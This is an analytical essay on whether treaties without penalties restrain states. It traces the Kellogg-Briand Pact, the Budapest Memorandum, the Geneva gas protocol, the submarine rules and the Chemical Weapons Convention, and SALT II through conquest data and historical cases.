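Fifteen states signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) in Paris. It is usually called the Kellogg-Briand Pact, after the American secretary of state and the French foreign minister. In the first article, the parties condemn war as a way to resolve international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In the second, they agree to settle all their disputes peacefully.

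The Kellogg-Briand Pact set up no court and no sanctions. The nearest thing to a penalty is a line in the preamble saying that a party that goes to war should lose the treaty's benefits. Governments agreed in letters before the signing that each could still defend itself, and Kellogg added that each would judge for itself whether it was acting in self-defense.

The pact's supporters disagreed about enforcement. In *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews with a reply by Hathaway and Shapiro, the historian Stephen Wertheim contrasts two campaigners. James Shotwell, a Canadian-born historian, saw the pact as a step towards law backed by the threat of force. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, thought that using force to uphold a ban on war defeated its purpose. French officials had gone further than Shotwell in 1917 and 1918, when they planned a league of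 nations with graded sanctions and an international army, but President Wilson pushed the plan aside.

Levinson's version won largely because of the US Senate, which had refused to join the League of Nations partly because membership might oblige Americans to fight in other countries' wars. William Borah, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, had helped defeat the League but supported a pact without sanctions. The United States would probably not have joined a pact with sanctions. The Senate approved Levinson's version by 85 votes to 1, and 63 states eventually joined.

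Of the fifteen original signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, only Ireland stayed out of the Second World War. Commentators have been scornful of the pact ever since, and one, quoted by Lawfare, called it "the international equivalent of an air kiss".

### Manchuria and the refusal to recognise conquest

In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese saboteurs and used the explosion as an excuse to occupy the region. The following January the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about by breaking the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The League of Nations soon took the same position.

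Until then, a state that won a war could normally expect other states to recognize its title to the land it had taken. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that non-recognition, a form of outcasting, made conquest less profitable because a conqueror could not easily sell the territory's resources or get its mail delivered. Within four years, other states had therefore added a penalty to a treaty whose text contained almost nothing about penalties.

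The penalty did not make Japan withdraw from Manchuria. Japan set up a puppet state there, left the League and held the territory until its defeat in 1945. Governments also applied the penalty inconsistently. Britain and France recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but the United States never recognised the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and it let their diplomats keep working in America for half a century. When the three countries broke away in 1991, they could say they were resuming their independence rather than claiming it for the first time.

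Hathaway and Shapiro doubt that Stimson would have refused recognition without the pact, because he cited it in his notes as the reason. But the United States had sent Japan a similar note in 1915, refusing to recognise any agreement that harmed China's territorial integrity. The pact gave Stimson a broader principle and other governments a reason to join him, though he might have protested without it.

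### What lawyers built on the pact

The pact also changed what countries outside a war could lawfully do. Under the older rules, a neutral state had to treat both sides alike, so it could not arm the victim of an attack while refusing to trade with the attacker. The legal scholar Hersch Lauterpacht advised the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the pact had destroyed the basis for this duty. Jackson used the argument in a 1941 speech to defend Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied American arms to Britain and its allies. Roosevelt wanted to help Britain in any case, but the pact made it easier to defend punishing an aggressor as lawful.

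At Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, the Allies charged German leaders with crimes against peace, which meant planning and waging aggressive war. The defence objected that no law had made this a crime when the defendants acted. The judges answered that states had renounced war in a 1928 pact, so anyone who planned such a war was acting criminally. They admitted that the pact named no crime and set up no court, but pointed out that the same was true of the 1907 Hague rules on warfare, which courts had long enforced against individuals. Twelve defendants were convicted of waging aggressive war. Most were also convicted of other crimes, but Rudolf Hess was imprisoned for life solely for crimes against peace.

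The political scientist John Mueller, another reviewer, thinks the victors would have held trials even without the pact. He also notes that Stalin, Hitler's accomplice in 1939, was not tried. Although the legal reasoning relied on a text, the trial was possible only because Germany had been defeated.

The United Nations Charter bans any threat or use of force, whereas the Kellogg-Briand Pact covered only "war", a word Japan avoided by calling its invasion of China an incident. The Charter also has the Security Council behind it, while the pact had no institution.

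### Counting conquests

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Shapiro try to show that the pact changed conduct. They and 18 law students collected records of more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014, mostly from the Correlates of War database, and identified 254 that involved military conflict.

According to Brazeal's *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict*, their coding rules excluded the recapture of land whose seizure other states had never recognised, so they counted Japan's occupation of Manchuria but not China's recovery of it. The rules also excluded interventions that changed or protected a government without annexing land, such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

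| Period | Conquests per year | Land taken per year | A state's yearly chance of suffering a conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 km² | 1.33% |
| 1929–1948 | Slightly fewer | Slightly less | 1.8% |
| 1949–2014 | 0.26 | 14,950 km² | 0.17% |

Conquests became about 80 per cent rarer, and the land taken each year fell by 95 per cent. The last column slightly exaggerates the change because the number of states more than tripled, which lowers each state's risk even if the number of conquests stays the same.

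Conquest fell sharply two decades after the pact. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that conquests between 1928 and 1948 did not last. In Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, they stress that the Allies reversed seizures going back to 1928, eleven years before the war began.

Brazeal's simpler explanation is that the Axis powers made most of those conquests and then lost the war. The Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and took land from Germany, Poland, Japan, Romania and Finland. Japan lost Korea and Italy lost Libya, though they had taken both before 1928. If the pact's date had decided which conquests stood, Japan would have had a good claim to keep Korea. The cases are few, but most fit Brazeal's explanation better.

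The starting date is also a problem, because an average for 1816 to 1928 hides the low level of conquest in the 1920s and makes the pact look like the start of a decline that was already under way. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, the historian Nicholas Mulder points out that imperial conquest peaked in the 1880s and had fallen to the level of the 1820s by the 1920s. In the same database, he finds only two forcible transfers between March 1921 and April 1928, an American annexation of a Pacific reef and Lithuania's seizure of the Klaipėda region, which together covered about 2,850 square kilometres.

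*Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) finds that European empires took no formally established colonies from one another between 1815 and 1914, although they conquered other peoples with great violence. Goettlich attributes this restraint to shared legal rules, which protected only those whom Europeans considered civilised.

### Can anyone isolate the pact's effect?

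The UN Charter, nuclear weapons, a lasting American military presence in Europe and Asia, and the GATT trade rules all arrived between 1945 and 1949. Each could help explain why conquest declined, but their effects are hard to separate because they came so close together. Researchers also lack a good comparison group of non-members, because nearly every state of the time had joined the pact.

None of the rival explanations is complete. Nuclear weapons make conquest dangerous where a nuclear power might respond, but they explain less about Africa, where governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders inherited from colonial rule and have mostly done so. American power protected some countries, notably Kuwait in 1991, though Mueller thinks peace among the major powers would have come without it. He gives more weight to revulsion at the First World War. The evidence on trade is mixed. Mulder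 notes that conquest returned when the world economy broke down in the 1930s, but the late nineteenth century had both extensive trade and conquest.

Brazeal thinks the Charter could have made conquest illegal on its own. Hathaway and Shapiro answer such objections with the analogy of two fires that burn down a house. Each fire is a cause, even though either would have been enough. They add that nuclear weapons could serve conquest as well as deterrence, so something must explain why states mainly use them to deter. That is a good argument that a rule against conquest matters, but the rule could have come from the Charter or from changing attitudes.

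We can trace the pact's influence on Stimson's notes, Jackson's speech and the Nuremberg judgment because the people involved cited it. Its share of the later decline in conquest cannot be traced, and the evidence supports calling it a contributor to that decline but not the main cause.

Conquest has also declined less than the totals suggest. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) counts attempts at conquest and finds that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the value of the land seldom explains these seizures. Soldiers often want to be seen taking it, sometimes to advance their careers. Small seizures are also less likely to provoke a war or sanctions, so the pattern is roughly what we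 would expect if governments both respect the rule and fear the response.

### What Ukraine was promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons. In return it received reactor fuel, help with dismantling and the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. In this short document Russia, the United States and Britain promised:

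- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter;
- not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
- to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons;
- not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
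- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

If one of the three invaded with ordinary weapons, the others' only specific duty was to consult. Even the promise to go to the Security Council was weak against Russia, which could veto any action there.

American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for commitments to defend allies, like those in NATO. The United States was not willing to fight for Ukraine, and a treaty requiring it to do so would have needed the Senate's consent. The Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees", so the Americans had the other side confirm that it was meant in the weaker sense of "assurances". Ukrainian leaders understood the difference, although many Ukrainians later felt misled.

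Governments also disagree about whether the memorandum is legally binding. American diplomats said in 2013 that a matching document for Belarus was not binding, but Ukraine registered its own memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty in 2014. The question hardly matters for Russia, because the UN Charter already prohibited it from attacking Ukraine.

### What happened when Russia broke the promise

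Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014, and Russia annexed it. Ukraine requested the consultations that the memorandum provided for. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was also in the city, did not attend. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, and that Russia had signed nothing with it. Under international law, a state's promises to its neighbour still bind it after the neighbour changes governments.

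In the UN General Assembly, 100 states voted to affirm Ukraine's borders and 11 voted against. Western governments restricted Russian banks and oil companies, banned most business with Crimea and expelled Russia from the G8. American companies stopped processing card payments on the peninsula. But the United States did not approve the sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine until 2017, and Europe kept buying Russian gas.

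In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country, and in September it claimed to annex four more regions. This time 143 states voted to reject the annexations and five voted against. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and sent Ukraine enough weapons to help it survive as a state.

If the memorandum's purpose was to stop a Russian invasion, it failed. The nineteen years before 2014 are poor evidence that it worked earlier, since Russia may not have wanted to invade then. The events also support the view that compliance depends largely on expected punishment, because Russia received a moderate punishment in 2014 and then launched a much worse attack in 2022. Putin may have expected a similar punishment the second time, although he also seems to have expected a quick victory.

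The response in 2022 shows that breaking a promise can have serious consequences even when the text prescribes no penalty. It is less clear that the memorandum caused that response, because Western governments also feared for their own security and the invasion would have violated the Charter anyway. Georgia had no such document and received far less help when Russia invaded in 2008, but Russia did not try to take over the whole country, so we can infer little about the text's effect from the comparison.

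Whether Ukraine should have signed the Budapest Memorandum depends on its alternatives. No country offered it a security guarantee. To keep the warheads, Ukraine would have had to gain control of them, maintain them without Russian help and risk isolation while its economy was collapsing. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them anyway, because no promise would protect it from Russia. He was right about the promise, but nobody knows whether Ukraine could have built a working deterrent before Russia or the West stopped it.

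### The ban on conquest in 2025 and 2026

Non-recognition had begun to weaken before 2025. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. In February 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution condemning Russia's invasion, and an American peace plan leaked that November would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that recognition of Russia's gains could tempt other powers. If Hathaway and Shapiro are right that non-recognition made conquest unprofitable, a settlement recognising those gains would do more damage to the ban on conquest than the invasion did.

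President Trump also threatened to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal, as Goettlich notes. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the ban on conquest rather than abandon it.

The United States used force elsewhere without annexing land. From September 2025 it killed people on boats that it said were carrying drugs. In January 2026 its forces attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. It joined Israel in attacking Iran in June 2025, and the two fought Iran again in 2026. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) distinguishes toppling a government from taking its territory, and Hathaway and Shapiro's coding rules would not count such operations as conquests. But the parties to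 the 1928 pact renounced war, not just annexation. Wertheim objects that judging the pact by the number of conquests changes the standard it set, and the events of 2025 and 2026 strengthen his objection.

Governments have mostly continued to offer legal reasons for using force. Putin cited the Charter's self-defence article when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States told the Security Council that its 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, described its campaign against the boats as an armed conflict with drug cartels, and called the capture of Maduro law enforcement. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice treated such excuses as confirming the rule. However, they are easy to make, and they restrain a government only if somebody is prepared to reject the bad ones.

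In January 2026, Trump told the *New York Times* that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him. When asked whether his administration had to obey international law, he said it did, but that this depended on how one defined it.

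## Why did the gas ban survive the Second World War when submarine limits did not?

The Kellogg-Briand Pact did not prevent the Second World War, but states had also made treaties on how to fight wars. One banned poison gas, and another limited submarine attacks on merchant ships. Both were responses to the First World War, neither had a penalty clause, and Britain, France, Germany and Italy had accepted both. These four countries did not use gas against one another during the war in Europe, but the submarine rules broke down within months.

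### Two rules without penalties

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), usually called the Geneva Protocol, is barely a page long and provides for no inspectors. Its parties agreed not to use gas or germs in war, but they could still acquire and stockpile both, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy or its allies used such weapons first, which turned the ban into a promise not to use them first. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970.

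The submarine rules began as Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. When most of that treaty was about to expire in 1936, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reaffirmed the article in a separate protocol, as *Submarine and Place of Safety* recounts. Germany joined within weeks. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu, in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), lists 53 parties to the agreement and describes it as still in force.

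Under these rules, a submarine had to treat merchant ships as a surface warship would. Before sinking a ship, it had to put everyone aboard in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was close.

### The submarine rules break down

Hitler at first ordered his submarines to follow the rules, partly because he hoped to make peace with Britain. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Over the following months the German navy lifted one restriction after another, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, told his crews not to rescue survivors.

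Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. In May 1940 it announced that it would sink all ships found at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal tried Dönitz. The French history website PHDN reproduces its judgment. The judges did not convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the 1936 protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in certain zones and by forbidding rescues. The defence argued that stopping to rescue people would endanger a submarine. The judges answered that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass.

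The tribunal nevertheless did not punish Dönitz for these breaches. It cited Britain's Skagerrak order and written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day at war. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes. The tribunal treated the submarine rules as valid law but would not punish a German for what the victors had also done.

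### Gas against enemies who could not reply

*The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that Germany built up about 70,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, Britain 35,000 and the United States 135,000. The German stock included nerve gases, which the Allies did not have. Yet the main European powers hardly used gas on the battlefield. Germany did, however, murder millions of prisoners with gas in its camps.

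Italy had used gas a few years earlier in Ethiopia, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Ethiopia had joined two weeks before Italy invaded in October 1935. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) describes how Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas, which blisters the skin, on soldiers who wore sandals or went barefoot. An American intelligence bulletin put the number of mustard bombs at 4,336. A Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to gas.

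Italy argued that the Protocol allowed gas in reply to war crimes and accused the Ethiopians of using expanding bullets. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions for the invasion, but it did not stop the gas attacks. Britain and France, its strongest members, still hoped for Italy's help against Germany.

Japan used gas in China as many as 2,091 times, according to Walter Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017). Casualty estimates range from about 37,000 to 80,000. Few Chinese soldiers had gas masks, and a Japanese general later recalled that Chinese troops would run as soon as they met sneezing gas. Against American troops, Japanese soldiers used gas only in isolated incidents. In 1944 the Japanese army recalled its gas munitions from the front, in case a desperate unit used them and provoked the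 United States.

General Tojo, Japan's former prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that he had banned lethal gases but allowed some use of gases that made people cough or cry, because police all over the world used them. But Japanese forces had also used mustard gas. The subject came up at the Tokyo war crimes trials, but the court held nobody responsible, as *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* points out.

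### Retaliation and the price of obedience

Fear of retaliation fits this pattern well. In May 1942 Churchill warned Germany that if it used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would bomb military targets across Germany with gas. The next month Roosevelt made a similar threat to Japan on China's behalf. His threat was less successful, and Japan increased its use of the more dangerous gases in China during 1942 and 1943. The United States had too little gas in the Pacific for a large reprisal, and the Japanese may have doubted that it would take the risk for China.

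The Normandy landings of June 1944 gave Germany a strong reason to use gas. The German general Hermann Ochsner later wrote that gas could have made whole stretches of the coast impassable. But the Allies controlled the air and had planned to retaliate within 48 hours with two gas raids of 400 bombers each. German civilians were poorly protected, and the German army relied on horses but had too few gas masks for them. German officials also wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve gas. According to an often repeated account, this was partly because American publications had stopped mentioning insecticide research, which the United States was hiding to keep DDT secret. SIPRI concludes that Germany was effectively deterred.

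In the Atlantic, retaliation was a much weaker threat. Britain needed its merchant ships to feed itself, while Germany soon had few left on the open ocean for British submarines to sink. Germany was more afraid that submarine attacks would bring the United States into the war, as they had in 1917, so for two years it tried to avoid sinking American ships. In the Pacific, Japan depended on imports by sea far more than the United States did. Germany and the United States therefore gained the most from breaking the submarine rules and had the least to lose if their enemies broke them too.

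Navies had a great deal to gain by ignoring the submarine limits. A submarine is hard to find underwater but easy to sink on the surface, so a captain who surfaced to search a ship gave up his main advantage. He had no room for the ship's crew and few men to spare for sailing a captured vessel into port. An armed merchant ship could sink the submarine, and one with a radio could call for aircraft.

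Armies could do without gas more easily than navies could do without unrestricted submarine attacks. The effects of gas depended on the weather, the troops using it needed protective equipment too, and contaminated ground would have slowed the fast advances that Germany relied on in 1939 and 1940. In the repeated game, breaking the gas ban usually offered an uncertain gain followed quickly by a large loss, while breaking the submarine rules offered a large gain and, for Germany and the United States, a fairly small loss. Retaliation alone explains why states used gas on some enemies and not others. The submarine rules failed because of both the limited losses from retaliation and the military advantage that states would have given up by obeying.

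The United States in 1945 is the hardest case for this explanation. Germany had surrendered, Japan could do little to retaliate, and gas would have worked well against the Japanese soldiers dug into caves. The Protocol did not bind the United States, and in a June poll 40 per cent of Americans favoured using gas if it would save American lives. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), cite the Pacific war as evidence that fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint. Grunden's chapter supports Price and Tannenwald to some extent. It reports that General George Marshall proposed using gas in the planned invasion of Japan and that his superiors refused on "moral and policy grounds".

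The Americans also had practical reasons not to use gas against Japan. Until Germany surrendered in May, it could have retaliated in Europe for American gas attacks. By July, planners estimated that they would need 1,139,000 gas bombs for the first month, but only 248,000 were in the Pacific. Sending the rest would have used ships needed for invasion supplies, and the war ended before the invasion began. The Americans may have given up a useful weapon for moral reasons, which would be close to the evidence needed to show that rules can work without enforcement, but they were also far from ready to use it.

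### How gas became a forbidden weapon

Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared gas attacks so much when they were willing to risk firebombing, which could kill as many people. They argue that gas had acquired a special stigma, partly by accident. In 1899, before anyone had developed gas shells, governments banned them at a conference in The Hague, largely because the delegates thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking tariffs and military gas departments trying to survive exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, which frightened people into demanding a ban.

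At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like other weapons. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban instead. Delegates accepted it partly because they thought it only repeated old promises. The treaty containing the ban never came into effect, but negotiators at Geneva copied its ban on gas three years later.

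The stigma seems to have mattered most before the war. SIPRI judges that legal limits were "virtually irrelevant" to most wartime decisions about gas, because commanders had stronger reasons not to use it. But it finds that the law had helped to keep armies from accepting gas as a normal weapon, which left them unprepared to use it. In 1939 each side suspected the other of planning gas attacks, but neither was ready to start them. The rule thus had a modest effect even without penalties, although tight budgets and officers' dislike of gas also contributed to this lack of preparation.

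Stigma explains much less of the difference between gas and submarines. In 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people and provoking as much outrage as gas ever did. However, people condemned gas as a weapon but objected to only one way of using submarines. Navies kept building submarines and training crews, so they had the means to break the rules from the first day of the Second World War.

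The gas ban was also easier to follow than the submarine rules. The American strategist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple limit, while "some gas" invites argument about how much, where and against whom. The submarine rules were just as carefully worded, but a captain had to judge through a periscope whether a ship was armed, was resisting or was a merchant ship at all. The other side could take his mistakes for deliberate breaches. Still, clearer submarine rules would probably not have survived, because the American order of 1941 deliberately broke the existing ones. The gas ban was not entirely clear either, as Tojo's excuse about tear gas shows.

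Stigma might also explain the gas attacks on Ethiopia and China. Price and Tannenwald argue that European governments regarded gas as unacceptable between "civilised" nations, and they quote Italian claims that Ethiopia was not one. But Ethiopia also could not retaliate with gas. Since the victims were both despised and nearly defenceless against gas, we cannot tell from these cases whether contempt or defencelessness mattered more.

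### What each military was used to

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that whether states kept or broke wartime limits on gas and submarines depended largely on their armed forces' settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's navy saw submarines as a way to destroy trade and pressed to use them freely. Britain's navy expected battleships to decide the war at sea and saw submarines mainly as support for them, so it followed the rules for longer. Neither country's army had much interest in gas.

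Legro's theory helps explain why the two navies behaved differently in the first months, which neither stigma nor the wording of the rules can explain. It also explains why Germany did not prepare to use gas early in the war, when the threat of retaliation was weaker. It works less well for the American navy, which his study did not cover. Before the war, that navy trained submarine crews mainly to attack warships and expected them to obey the rules. Its leaders dropped both habits as soon as war began, because Japan's dependence on shipping made unrestricted attacks attractive. Habit can delay a breach or make it less likely, but it did not stop the American navy when the advantage of breaking the rules was that large.

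### Iraq and a weak response

The Protocol's next major test was the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and soon added nerve gas. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, but the Security Council only issued condemnations, some of which did not name Iraq. Western and Arab governments wanted to prevent an Iranian victory, and the United States gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions while knowing that Iraq was using gas. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, with gas, killing between 3,000 and 5,000 people.

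Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war. Even then, according to Price and Tannenwald, its leaders said that they supported the general ban and claimed a right to defend their territory. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the attacks in July 1988 by telling critics that they lived "on a civilized continent". Like the American excuses in the *Nicaragua* case, his argument did not dispute the rule itself, although this did not help the people Iraq had gassed.

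Iraq still had chemical weapons in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait, but it did not use them against the coalition. The American secretary of state had warned Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, of severe consequences. The text of the Geneva Protocol had not changed since Iraq gassed Halabja in 1988, but Iraq now faced enemies who could destroy its government. This case comes close to supporting the claim that law depends on enforcement.

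### Adding inspectors

According to NTI, governments met in Paris in January 1989 and reaffirmed the Protocol. Four years later they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It allows tear gas for policing but not as a method of warfare.

Members must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on another member's territory, although none has ever done so. If a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures against it or refer the case to the Security Council.

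By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stock, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had eliminated all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some governments probably wanted to be rid of old weapons that were expensive to guard. But they could give them up more safely if inspectors could confirm that their rivals were doing the same, and the Geneva Protocol had not provided for inspections.

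### Syria

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by an American estimate. Price (2013) noted in *The World's Red Line* that the use of gas had moved the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 casualties of the war had not. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia then arranged for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons, and by June 2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force seems to have been decisive, but the convention provided the procedure and the inspectors needed for disarmament.

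The disarmament was incomplete. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 onwards, and inspectors could not simply remove the country's chlorine because it has many ordinary uses, such as treating water. In April 2017 the government used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun, and killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syria, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation's staff identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that a government fighting for survival could easily bear.

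The United States also fired missiles at Syria in April 2017, and again with Britain and France a year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people. The convention did not authorise these strikes, and many lawyers thought they violated the UN Charter. Large gas attacks stopped after the 2018 strikes, though by then the Syrian government was winning the war and had less need of them. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors back, and they suspected that more than a hundred sites were connected to the old programme, several times as many as Assad had declared.

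### Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and of using tear gas to drive them out of their trenches. The OPCW later found tear gas in samples from the front, but its reports did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use of such chemicals was widespread. By then Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 attacks and linked at least three deaths directly to them. The allegations have continued into 2026. Russia denies them and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

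In November 2023 OPCW members voted Russia off the organisation's executive council. The United States, Britain and the European Union have since imposed sanctions on Russian military units and officers over chemical weapons. These add little to the sanctions Russia already faces for invading Ukraine, and Russia can veto stronger measures in the Security Council.

Inspection has made it much harder for a state to keep a large arsenal or to deny using gas, but the formal penalties have done little to stop the states that broke the ban. The convention also removed the threat that restrained Germany in 1944. Its members may not keep gas even for retaliation, so Ukraine cannot lawfully respond to gas with gas. Russia risks a response from other governments instead, and so far that has been much less severe than the retaliation Germany faced. Even so, the allegations mostly concern tear gas and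 chloropicrin in small munitions, often dropped from drones, rather than nerve gas across a whole front. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much of that restraint is due to the ban and how much to a military judgement that nerve gas would not be useful enough to justify the effort.

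## Can nuclear agreements restrain states without legal force or penalties?

The Geneva Protocol had no penalties, but it legally bound its parties. Several nuclear agreements have lacked legal force for part or all of their duration. No treaty in force capped American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range missiles and bombers from October 1977 to December 1994. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, acknowledge this gap, which arose because the first agreement on offensive weapons expired and its successor, SALT II, was never ratified. It complicates the report by Isachenkov and Keaten (2026), in *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*, that the two largest arsenals had no caps for the first time in more than half a century when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. For the first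 nine years of the earlier gap, both governments largely kept to the agreed numbers anyway.

### What a signature requires

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless its entry into force is unduly delayed. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it has treated this rule as customary international law.

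The duty requires much less than complying with the treaty. A signatory that has ten more missiles than an unratified treaty would allow probably does not defeat the treaty's purpose, because it can still scrap them before the treaty takes effect. A nuclear test is different because nobody can undo the explosion or unlearn its results. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council stated that any nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the 1996 test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) treats their statement as public confirmation of a legal duty that every signatory already had.

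A government can escape this duty simply by declaring that it does not intend to join the treaty. In 2002 the United States told the United Nations in a letter that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, and that its signature therefore created no obligations. It has sent no such letter about the test ban treaty, although the Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 and the first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. Lawyers can argue about whether those acts already released the United States from the duty, but no court is likely to decide the question.

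### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped missile launchers and heavy bombers rather than warheads, with tighter limits on missiles that carried several warheads for different targets. The two governments also exchanged figures for the weapons they had at the time.

| Category | Limit | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
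| Multiple-warhead missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Land-based multiple-warhead missiles | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The SALT II treaty would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250 launchers by the end of 1981, while the United States could have complied by disposing of a few old bombers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Both governments said they would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called it fatally flawed when he ran for president, but in 1982 he too promised not to undercut it.

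The Soviet Union increased its land-based multiple-warhead missiles to 818, two short of the treaty's limit, and stopped there. In 1985 a new American submarine, the *Alaska*, was about to push the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles. Reagan disliked the treaty, and it had no legal force, but he stayed within the limit by having the navy retire an older submarine with 16 working missiles.

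The United States accused the Soviet Union of developing two new types of land-based missile when the treaty allowed one, and of encoding test data that American monitors needed. Parallel promises may have been enough to keep the numbers steady, but they did not produce the one large cut that the treaty required, since the Soviet Union never scrapped the 250 launchers.

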